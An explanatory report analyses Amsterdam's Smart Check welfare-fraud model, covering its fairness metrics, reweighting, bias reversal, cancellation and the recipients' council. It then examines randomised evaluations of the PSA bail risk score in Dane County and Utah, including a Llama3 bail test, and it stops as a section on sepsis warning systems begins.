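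Most of the figures come from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The city gave them the model's code on request, but privacy law kept it from sharing applicants' records. So the journalists sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this required some trust, and that the city could not exactly reproduce all of its own earlier results.

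### Fewer investigations, better chosen

A caseworker in Amsterdam reviews every welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the applicant's home. Payments may be late during the investigation. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases, according to figures from city policy adviser Harry Bodaar in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The Smart Check model was to take over the caseworker's first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It expected to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

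Amsterdam's officials had reason to be careful, because the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam had also once used a "Fraud Scorecard" that treated education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors.

For Smart Check, the city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each feature adds to a score. It used 15 features, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal a person's likely ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

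The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of these cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The gap is unsurprising, since somebody had already found the training cases suspicious enough to investigate, but it later caused problems. The city also admitted that the labels were partly a matter of interpretation. If staff had been stricter about one group's paperwork, the model could have learned to treat that group more strictly too.

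### Four ways to count wrong flags

The city wanted the model to perform equally well for different groups, but performance can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports gives four measures for the original model.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Flags ÷ all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ flags | 33.33% | 39.60% |
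| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ blameless applicants | 43.88% | 25.86% |

An applicant is blameless here if their application did not merit investigation. Statistical parity would require the model to flag the same share of each group. The model looks harder on Dutch applicants when judged by the false discovery rate, because its flags on them were more likely to be mistaken, but it looks harder on non-Dutch applicants on the other three measures.

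We can calculate from the percentages that, of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, the model rightly flagged about 35, wrongly flagged 18, missed 24 and rightly left 23 alone. For Dutch applicants the numbers were, in the same order, 21, 14, 26 and 39. About 60 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants therefore merited investigation, against 47 of every 100 Dutch ones. Both figures are far too high for ordinary applications, so they probably describe cases more like the training data.

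The measures disagree because of that difference between the groups. They are linked as follows:

false positive share = share flagged × false discovery rate = blameless share × false positive rate

If the city had cut wrong flags among non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch level of 13.7 per 100 and changed nothing else, the false positive shares would have been equal. But only 40 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants were blameless, compared with 53 of every 100 Dutch applicants. A blameless non-Dutch applicant would therefore still have had a 34 per cent chance of a wrong flag, compared with 26 per cent for a blameless Dutch applicant. The false discovery rate for non-Dutch applicants would have fallen to 28 per cent, widening the gap on that measure from 6 points to 12.

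When groups differ in how many people merit investigation, no model can equalise all four measures unless it wrongly flags no one. A model can still narrow the gaps on all four. One that flagged 39 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants, 25 rightly and 14 wrongly, would have done so, but it would have missed 35 who merited investigation instead of 24, which a city might not accept. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the problem when it compares it to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another.

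Amsterdam decided to equalise the false positive share because investigations hurt people who have done nothing wrong, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly across groups. It considered the false discovery rate too much a measure of the model's efficiency. The false positive share is also easy to obtain, since staff only need to check the applications that the model flags. However, it counts people whose applications merit investigation, and who therefore can't be wrongly flagged. An honest applicant would probably care more about the false positive rate, which excludes those people.

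### The silent trial

The city's analysts ran the model in May 2022 on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 per cent more often than women.

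The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, so it could compare the model with the existing process, which few organisations do. Caseworkers made more mistakes about women and Dutch nationals, so the model was not simply reproducing their pattern of errors, although it had learned from past investigations.

The city was expected to cancel the project unless the team could correct the bias, so the team reweighted the training data to make some past cases count more than others. In an invented example, staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 50 of 100 Western cases worth investigating, or 55 per cent overall. The team counts each non-Western case with that label as 0.92 of a case and each of the others as 1.13. For Western cases, the weights are 1.1 and 0.9. Both groups then have a weighted rate of 55 per cent, so features that merely indicate nationality no longer help the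 model predict the label.

After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the developers had corrected only for nationality, and the model's bias against men was unchanged. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be flagged, and reweighting widened that gap. The city did not notice because its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

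Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought such problems would keep turning up. He wrote to officials that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still be unfair to migrant women. If the city fixed that, the model could still be unfair to migrant women in certain postcodes. Each group is smaller than the last, which makes unfairness harder to test for.

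### The live pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the reweighted model in a live pilot, which Lighthouse Reports dates to June to August 2023. According to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, when the model flagged an application, one employee checked whether it was worth investigating, another investigated, and a third decided on the benefit. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

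These safeguards did not improve the model's choices. The model was supposed to reduce investigations, but they mostly increased, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. The bias reversed, with women now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Since the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications.

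openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, tells it differently. By its account, the final evaluation found that Smart Check appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The claim about false positives is hard to square with the investigation's findings, which rest on detailed counts that the city itself supplied. The claim about bias is more believable. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, also said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination.

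The pilot may have been too small to show whether the model was biased against women. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22 per cent figure. If 800 men and 800 women had applied, and the model had wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time. With twice as many wrong flags in each group, the chance would be only about 3 per cent. A city that plans to stop a system if it finds bias should work out beforehand how many cases it needs to detect that bias.

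### Known and unknown causes

The extra investigations probably happened because the threshold was too low. Suppose half of the training cases merited investigation but only 7 per cent of real applications did. In the training data, a score of 0.56 would mean odds of 56 to 44 that a case merited investigation. Among real applications, the starting odds are 7 to 93 instead of even, so the same score would mean odds of (56 ÷ 44) × (7 ÷ 93), or a chance of about 9 per cent. To flag only people with at least a 56 per cent chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

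Lighthouse Reports considers this fault easy to fix, and it probably was. Oddly, the silent trial had not exposed it, even though that trial also used recent applications. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of flags but not necessarily made them fairer.

Nobody has explained why the bias reversed. Reweighting might have overcorrected for nationality, but then the tests after reweighting should have shown it. Overcorrection also doesn't easily explain the change from men to women, since the developers had not adjusted for sex. The mix of applicants may have changed between 2021 and 2023, investigators may have judged flagged cases differently once their judgement had consequences, or the numbers may have been too small to be reliable. To tell these explanations apart, the city would have needed a random sample of applications that investigators checked without knowing the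 score.

### When the city stopped

Accounts differ on when the pilot was cancelled. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to stop it. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to autumn 2024, but this must be a mistake, because it also places the end nearly a year after the reporting began, and the reporters had made their first request in January 2023. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city council agreed to the decision on 17 April, after seeing the final evaluation, so the year must be 2024.

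Groot Wassink later said that a pilot showing "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify. De Koning and others had wanted about 12 more months to refine the model. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. However, existing staff did much of the work, and the full cost is uncertain.

### The recipients' council

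The Participatieraad, or participation council, had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, while the model was still in development. After two more meetings, the council advised the city in March 2022 to stop.

It objected to features such as year of birth, because treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It argued that the city was using too much personal data to find very little fraud, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. It was also concerned that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

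The city removed age and other features that might introduce bias, and took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly. It later published an entry in the Algorithm Register. It did not accept the advice to stop, and the recipients' council withdrew from the project. De Koning thought the council's members would never have agreed, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. Anke van der Vliet, a member, said they had distrusted the plan from the start and had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

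openresearch.amsterdam calls this participation crucial. It did change the model, but the city acted on the objections that it could meet by editing a list of features, and left the main one unanswered. Crawford and Calo's criticism of values in design applies here, as the recipients could influence how the city built Smart Check but not whether it did. Elected politicians had even less influence. City council members first heard of the project in March 2023, the month in which the pilot was originally due to begin.

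The privacy argument is weaker than it looks, because caseworkers already read every application, including the 97 per cent without fraud. The warning about discrimination was partly right. Problems did emerge, but they concerned nationality, sex and parenthood, whereas the recipients' council had named age.

The city council abolished the recipients' council on 24 January 2024. The official notice (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly, and promises a replacement. Until the replacement was in place, the city was to consult organisations that represent benefit recipients.

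### Recipients' trust in AI decisions

Officials might hope to do without such a body by surveying the public or by imagining themselves in recipients' position. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) tested how well either would work. They surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain about AI that decides benefit claims faster than public servants but wrongly rejects more of them.

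The first survey had 987 American participants, a fifth of whom were receiving benefits. Each rated 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). The AI was one to six weeks faster than the usual eight weeks and made 5 to 30 per cent more wrongful rejections. Some participants answered for themselves, while others guessed how the other group, benefit recipients or non-recipients, would answer. The second survey had 1,462 participants in Britain, with roughly equal numbers of claimants and non-claimants. It concerned a real benefit, Universal Credit, and paid participants for accurate guesses.

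| Result | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful rejections accepted per week saved | 2.4 points | 5 points |
| How much lower claimants rated the AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| Non-claimants' overestimate of claimants' ratings | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| Claimants' underestimate of non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not significant) |

An average of all the answers would therefore have overstated how much claimants accept AI, and so would a well-meaning official's guess. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits did not make people's guesses noticeably better. In Britain, people who disliked a proposed system also expected to trust the government less if it adopted that system. Telling participants that they could appeal to a human had no significant effect on their preferences. On average, they slightly preferred a public servant even when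 the AI was just as fast and accurate.

In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave about half as much weight to speed as non-claimants did, and slightly less weight to errors. Their greater reluctance therefore does not seem to come from a greater fear of wrongful rejection. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants care about other things that non-claimants overlook. Privacy and democratic control, which worried the recipients' council, could be among them, but the surveys did not cover either.

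The differences are modest, about 6 points out of 100, and the choices were hypothetical. Participants never saw an AI that made fewer mistakes than people, which is what Amsterdam hoped for. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) uses Smart Check to introduce the study, but the surveys were about deciding claims, while Smart Check only chose which claims to investigate. The study is better evidence for asking recipients directly than for any particular view they hold on fraud detection.

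### Whether to have built it at all

People involved in the project draw opposite lessons from it. De Koning had liked its scientific approach, in which the city would test whether the model worked rather than insist that it did. On this view, the assessment succeeded because the silent trial found one bias before it could hurt anyone, the live pilot found others, and the city stopped after about 1,600 applications. Chicago's police, by contrast, went through several versions of their list without evaluating the later ones.

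Supporters also point to the flaws of the alternative. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it was a decision to go back to caseworkers, whose own mistakes fell more often on women and Dutch nationals. The ethics consultant Jiahao Chen asks why AI should have to meet a higher standard than caseworkers do. Six weeks before the cancellation, the city's executive had made a similar argument in a reply to the local audit office, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2023). The executive called a ban on algorithms undesirable and unnecessary, and agreed with the auditors that bias in human decisions is at least as hard to detect as bias in algorithms.

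This argument would be stronger if the city had then addressed its caseworkers' bias. It promised a report on the subject but postponed it several times. A 2024 draft letter to the city council, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Raadsinformatiebrief Afdoening motie*, says that a second person checks every decision on an application and that staff can take a course on working without prejudice. Neither measure would reveal whether caseworkers still send too many women to the investigators.

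Critics reply that the city should have rejected the idea at conception. In November 2023, De Zwart advised the city to stop because the model would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and because nobody had shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk. The pilot supports the second reason better than the first, because the model's flags were hardly more accurate than the caseworkers' and so offered little benefit to justify any harm.

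Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026) makes the most thorough case against such systems. It defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule, and calls for a ban on systems that do this in social security, policing and migration, even if a human makes the final decision. Amnesty drew on 133 academic publications and its earlier investigations. It wants public bodies to stop using these systems now, without waiting for legislation, according to van Trigt's *Amnesty International* (2026), an article in a Dutch magazine on public administration.

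Amnesty argues that there is no reliable record of who has committed benefit fraud, so developers use substitutes such as mistakes on a form, and that past investigations show only what investigators looked for. It also warns of performative effects, because closer scrutiny of a group uncovers more violations in it. Smart Check's labels did come from earlier investigations and reflected a subjective judgement, but its pilot was too short to show any performative effect.

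Amnesty also rejects the usual safeguards. Removing nationality from the data does not help much, because other features, such as living arrangements, carry some of the same information. Amsterdam's first model, for example, was biased by nationality even though it had no nationality feature. Amnesty regards fairness corrections as a statistical substitute for dealing with the inequalities behind the data. Human review comes too late, because the system has already singled the person out, and reviewers may trust the system too much.

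Amnesty argues that it is unfair to treat people as suspects because they resemble past offenders, unless something they did points to fraud, and that a higher detection rate cannot justify doing so. This is the most important disagreement between the two sides, and no pilot could settle it. Even if Smart Check had halved the number of investigations and shown no bias, which would have given de Koning good grounds to continue, Amnesty would still have objected.

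Amnesty's prediction that profiling will inevitably target marginalised groups is easier to test, and Amsterdam's results only partly support it. The first model disadvantaged people with a non-Western nationality most, as Amnesty would expect, but the reweighted one made more mistakes about Dutch nationals. Amnesty's proposed ban would also not stop caseworkers from acting on hunches about certain kinds of applicants. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that has audited systems for government ministries, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions and without protected characteristics such as gender.

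Welfare agencies can also treat people unequally when they impose fines, which a perfectly fair model for choosing whom to investigate would not prevent. Dutch media reported in October that the fraud unit of the national benefits agency fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames*).

Amsterdam could have settled some of this before writing any code. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, complained that the city's many protocols had obscured political questions such as when profiling is justified. She also wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to contact residents in person. Bodaar has since said that the city will not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to benefits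 but have not applied. Such an algorithm could still overlook some groups, but people it flagged wrongly would get an unnecessary letter instead of a visit from an investigator.

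## A randomised trial of risk scores in a Wisconsin court

When Dane County, Wisconsin, introduced a risk score into its bail hearings in 2017, it showed the score in a random half of them and withheld it in the rest. This preserved the comparison with existing practice that Amsterdam lost in its live pilot. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) said they believed the county's trial was the first real-world randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions in criminal cases.

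The county has about 540,000 residents and includes Madison, the state capital. Campaigners had cited figures showing that 48 per cent of people in its jail were black, compared with 5 or 6 per cent of residents. Concern about racial disparities was one of the county's reasons for trying a risk score.

### From nine facts to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how an arrested person will behave if released before trial. Arnold Ventures, a foundation, paid researchers to develop it from past cases, and dozens of American jurisdictions now use it. Its nine inputs are the person's age and eight facts about the charge and criminal record, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It does not use race or gender. A fixed formula converts the inputs into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court hearing and one for the risk of new criminal activity,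 which means an arrest or citation for another offence. A yes-or-no flag marks a raised risk of violent crime.

The scores are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own Decision Making Framework, which combines them with local law, policy and resources to recommend bail and a level of supervision. Two people with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties.

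In Dane County, a judicial officer called a commissioner makes the first bail decision. A person given a signature bond pays nothing to leave jail but could owe money later for breaking the conditions, although the county rarely tries to collect it. If the commissioner sets cash bail, the person must deposit the money before leaving. State law limits cash bail to what is needed to bring the person back to court, so the score's forecasts of new crime should not affect the amount.

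Each hearing before the commissioner lasts three to seven minutes, and 20 to 40 people may appear in an afternoon, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The commissioner reads a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and hears from a prosecutor and a public defender. A risk score might help the commissioner decide in so little time.

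### Odd and even case numbers

Court staff numbered cases in the order they arrived and calculated scores for each one. The commissioner and both lawyers could see a printout of the scores and the recommendation only if the case number was even. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the researchers followed each case for two years.

The county was making other reforms at the time. A new rule had cut the median wait between arrival at the jail and the first hearing from 64.5 to 47.7 hours, and people could sign up for text messages reminding them of court dates. A study comparing the years before and after the score was introduced would have mixed its effects with those of the other reforms. This problem is common, because most places that researchers have studied adopted the score alongside other reforms. APPR's *PSA Research*, a summary from an initiative that supports improvements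 in pretrial practice, acknowledges this. In Dane County, the reforms applied to both odd- and even-numbered cases, so they cannot explain a difference between the two groups.

The trial tested slightly more than the effect of information on a commissioner. Commissioners rarely specified how closely the county should supervise a released person. When they didn't, the office in charge of supervision automatically used the framework's recommended level in even-numbered cases, while its staff used their own judgement in odd-numbered cases.

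### Decisions moved, outcomes did not

Danser, Greiner and colleagues published the final results in January 2024 in a summary, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. The table shows what happened to people who scored 5, the second-highest level, for new criminal activity.

| Decision at a score of 5 | Score withheld | Score shown | Change |
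|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% | −13 points |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% | +11 points |
| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% | +2 points (not significant) |

People with low scores tended to get more lenient decisions when the commissioner saw the score, so the changes largely cancelled out. In the first year's data, which cover 1,891 people's first arrests in the study, about 75 per cent got a signature bond whether or not the commissioner saw the score. However, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied significantly less in cases with a score. An institution might value that consistency for its own sake, although it does not make the decisions better.

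New criminal activity occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the score and 27 per cent of those without. Violent crime, missed hearings, days in jail before trial and measures of racial fairness also showed no significant change. The county had hoped for improvements in some or all of these.

The trial could not rule out a small effect. If it covered about 4,700 first arrests, as the researchers' published figures roughly imply, the margin of error on the one-point difference was about 2.5 points either way. The score could therefore have lowered new criminal activity by as much as 1.5 points or raised it by as much as 3.5. A large benefit is very unlikely, though, which fits with other research. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed studies of risk scores in criminal justice and concluded that the scores had so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing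 decisions.

The evidence that showing the score led to more lenient decisions for women is weaker than some accounts suggest. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports this effect as a finding, but Imai and colleagues called it only potentially suggestive. In their counts, 84 per cent of women got a signature bond when the score was shown and 79 per cent when it was not. With about 200 women in each group, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in five.

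### Weak forecasts or ineffective bail

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the score did a poor job of distinguishing high-risk from low-risk people in Dane County. Among people who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those scored as high risk for missing a hearing missed hearings only slightly more often than those scored as low risk.

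The score has done somewhat better elsewhere. Researchers often measure such tools by the "area under the curve" (AUC). For missed hearings, this is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed one had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. APPR lists values of about 0.61 to 0.68 for most of the score's forecasts in three counties in Georgia and Washington State. In New Jersey, 9 per cent of released people with the lowest score for new crime faced a new charge, compared with 53 per cent of those with the highest. The score is therefore informative, but a commissioner who has read the criminal record may already know most of what it conveys.

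The second explanation is that bail itself rarely changed what people did. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5 per cent of arrested people were deterrable, meaning they would misbehave under one bail decision but not under a stricter one. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) names the four possible types of person. The last column of the table applies the Dane County figures to an imaginary 1,000 people and assumes, for simplicity, that cash bail never makes anyone behave worse.

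| Type | After a signature bond | After cash bail | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new offence | No new offence | 730 |
| Preventable | New offence | No new offence | 50 |
| Hopeless | New offence | New offence | 220 |
| Backlash | No new offence | New offence | 0 |

A perfect risk score would identify all 270 people who would offend after a signature bond. But it would not show which of them cash bail would stop, because it predicts only what happens without cash bail. If the commissioner demanded cash from all 270, the court would prevent 50 offences. It would also make the other 220 people find money or stay in jail, which would not stop them from offending.

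The effect on the county's figures would be even smaller, because a score has an effect only when it changes a decision. Suppose it moves 100 of the 1,000 people from a signature bond to cash bail. If cash bail stops 5 per cent of them from offending, that prevents five offences and lowers the overall rate by half a percentage point. Even if a perfect score had picked all 100 from the future offenders, cash bail would stop only about 19 of them, and the trial would probably not have detected a fall of that size either. A more accurate score therefore cannot do much for a court if cash bail, its main tool, prevents so few offences. Reminders or help with transport might reduce missed hearings more, if people miss them because they forget or cannot get there.

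AMAS had a similar weakness, since it predicted who would find work rather than whom a course would help. The estimate of 5 per cent needs some caution because the county randomised the score, not bail, so any estimate of bail's effect depends on assumptions about why some people got cash bail and others did not. Imai and colleagues noted in their first analysis that they lacked some of the information the lawyers gave the commissioner. If prosecutors revealed dangers that were not in the records, people who got cash bail may have been riskier than they looked, and bail may have worked better than it seemed to.

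### Comparing the commissioner with the score

Counting new offences does not show whether commissioners made fewer mistakes. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) defines a mistake by what a person would do if given a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then offends, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have offended on a signature bond. Nobody can count the false positives directly, because those people never got a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

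Random assignment gets around this problem. The two halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if given a signature bond. Each of them gets either a signature bond, which is correct, or cash bail, which is a false positive. If the share of correct signature bonds is one point higher in one half, the share of false positives must be about one point lower there, even though the share of false positives in each half is unknown. The table applies this reasoning to Imai and colleagues' counts from the first year.

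| Result | Score withheld (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new offence (false negative) | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new offence (correct) | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |
| Cash bail that was not needed (false positive) | Unknown | Unknown | −0.7 points |

Counting both types of mistake, the share of mistaken decisions falls by a little under 2 points, but a simple margin of error is about 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues used a slightly updated version of the same data and adjusted for differences between the people in the two groups. They too found no significant change in either type of mistake, though they could have missed an improvement of a few points. They present the results as an illustration of the method because they had only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases.

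The method also assumes that the score can affect people only through the commissioner's choice of bond. The automatic supervision levels may violate this assumption, because two people with the same bond could have had different supervision depending on their case number. This could slightly distort the count of mistakes, but it does not undermine the trial's main comparison, which tests the score and the supervision together.

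The score alone never decided a case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues have to estimate how it would perform as a replacement for the commissioner. Where the two agree, there is no difference to measure. Where the score recommends cash bail and the commissioner gave a signature bond, the records show what the person did. Where the commissioner demanded cash and the score would not have, the records can't show what the person would have done without cash bail. For those people, the researchers calculate a best case and a worst case, then use both halves of the trial to narrow the range in which the truth lies.

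Commissioners went against the recommendation in slightly more than 30 per cent of cases, usually to be more lenient. Always following the score would have produced substantially more false positives (needless cash bail), with no significant change in false negatives (releasing someone who offends). The commissioner alone was clearly better than the score alone if a false positive is at least 1.78 times as bad as a false negative. At lower ratios the result was ambiguous, and the score alone was never clearly better. The abstract's statement that algorithms classify people worse than a judge is therefore too strong for anyone who considers the two mistakes equally bad.

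Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the commissioner should see the score, and found only the most extreme ones, with high scores for both missed hearings and new crime as well as the flag for violence. Showing the score in just those cases would have reduced mistakes by only about one percentage point.

### Testing a language model

Using the same method, Ben-Michael and colleagues tested a language model as a possible replacement for the commissioner. They gave Llama3, an open model from Meta, the PSA's inputs for each person and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. Like the score, it was harsher than the commissioner. It produced substantially more false positives in every group they examined, but generally no significant difference in false negatives.

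The Llama3 result is weak evidence about today's models, which are far more capable. The team does not seem to have tested a newer model. The web page for Ben-Michael and colleagues' article, updated in April 2026, lists no such test among the related papers, and the Utah study of June 2026 uses Llama3 only to process the text of police affidavits. Repeating the test would take little work, since researchers can use the method to evaluate any set of recommendations against the existing records, without a new trial. A newer model might well make better use of the affidavit, which Llama3 did not receive in the original test. Its recommendations would still have limited effect, because bail stops few people from offending.

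### Four counties in Utah

Danser and colleagues planned to test whether their explanations held in other places. *Triage Score*, by Imai and colleagues, reports the team's results from four Utah counties, covering 9,855 people's first arrests. Judges there made the first decision from documents, without a hearing. The researchers obtained everything the judges had seen, so they did not have to worry about unrecorded remarks by lawyers. They also randomised by defendant, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group.

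Judges in Utah were harsher than the score, while those in Dane County were more lenient. In 52.7 per cent of all cases decided without the score, Utah judges demanded cash bail when the score would have recommended release without it. With the score, that share fell to 46.1 per cent. Release without cash bail rose from about 18 to 24 per cent of cases. Combining the figures in the study's tables gives a rate of new criminal activity within two years of about 16 per cent without the score and 17 per cent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

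In Utah, the score seems to have spared some people cash bail without a measurable increase in crime. That is a better result than Dane County's, and it suggests that the same score can make one court more lenient without changing another's overall leniency, depending on how harsh the judges already were. The result is also consistent with the idea that cash bail prevents little crime, but does not prove it, because a small increase could have gone undetected.

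Imai and colleagues then asked whether judges made better decisions with the score. They weighed the harm of cash bail against the harm of new crime, and added a penalty for regret, such as when a judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well without it. The more harmful they assumed cash bail to be, the more often decisions made with the score were better, but under many other assumptions neither set of decisions was clearly better. They recommend that courts use "triage scores", which would estimate how a person would respond to each possible decision, but they have not yet built one.

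### What commissioners learn from the score

A commissioner who sees the score in every second case may also let it influence decisions in the other cases. After several months, the commissioner may notice that the score gives great weight to missed court dates and start doing the same in every case. If the score lowered the use of signature bonds for high-risk people from 60 to 45 per cent, and the commissioner's new habit lowered it to 52 per cent in cases without a score, the trial would measure an effect of 7 points instead of 15.

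Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that the opposite habit is also plausible. People like to be consistent, so a judge who gets a score only half the time may ignore it. In one of their models, a judge follows recommendations only after seeing them in more than a certain share of cases. If that share is 60 per cent, a trial that shows the judge half the scores finds no effect, but the same judge would always follow the score if the court showed all of them. In their other models, judges pay less attention when the score marks too many people as high-risk or makes too many visible mistakes.

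These simulations and arguments from psychology are not evidence that Dane County's commissioners behaved in any of these ways. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make influence between cases less likely, and they cite some evidence that it did not occur. But leaving out repeat arrests does not stop a commissioner from learning from other people's scores. Raji and Liu also point out that the data they re-examined from the first analysis involved only one judge. Almost two thousand cases can provide a precise estimate of how that judge responded, but very little information about how another judge would respond.

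The Swiss employment trial dealt with this problem by randomising caseworkers instead of clients. A court with one or two commissioners cannot do that, but a state could introduce the score in some counties before others, in random order. It would be better to show the score in a quarter of cases in some courts, half in others and all in the rest, which would reveal whether judges respond differently when they see it more often. Such a trial needs many courts, because ten counties provide only ten independent comparisons, however many cases each county has.

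*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study by Stevenson and Doleac, which found that Virginia judges used risk scores less in felony sentencing as the years passed and that the expected gains in public safety did not appear. An average over 30 months, as in Dane County, could hide an early effect that faded.

### Effects that reach both groups

Odd and even cases pass through the same court, so a trial that compares them cannot detect a change that affects both. Such a change probably occurred in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. After the county adopted the PSA along with other changes, courts relied less on money bail, but APPR reports that the greatest change came at a hearing held before anyone had completed the score. The researchers there thought that adopting the score had helped to change the local culture. If the same thing had happened in Dane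 County, the court would have become more lenient towards both groups, and the trial would have recorded no effect.

Risk scores could also affect plea bargaining. *Allen County* (Lowder, Lawson and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research showing that people jailed before trial are more likely to plead guilty and to get longer sentences than those who are released. A trial could compare guilty pleas in cases with and without a score, although pleas were not among the Dane County trial's main outcomes. But this comparison could not detect the effect of the scores if a prosecutor's office learned from them whom to press for a plea and then changed its offers to everyone, including defendants without scores.

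The same applies to money and public trust. Staff calculated scores for odd-numbered cases too, often 15 to 30 a day in total, so both groups incurred the cost of their time. Fewer days in jail might let a county close a wing, but it is unlikely to do so while half its cases still need the beds. Residents who object to a court's use of risk scores, or welcome it, will judge the court as a whole. To measure these effects, researchers would have to compare whole counties, using budgets, plea records and surveys of residents from before and after courts began using the score.

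## Two sepsis warning systems in American hospitals

The commissioner in Dane County saw a risk score while making a decision that was due anyway. A hospital alert often interrupts someone who is busy with another patient, so its effect depends heavily on who gets it and what the hospital expects that person to do. Two sepsis warning tools came into hospitals in very different ways. Epic Systems, whose software holds patient records for many American hospitals, supplies one as a finished product. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina built the other, Sepsis Watch, for its own emergency department.

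### What an alert asks of staff

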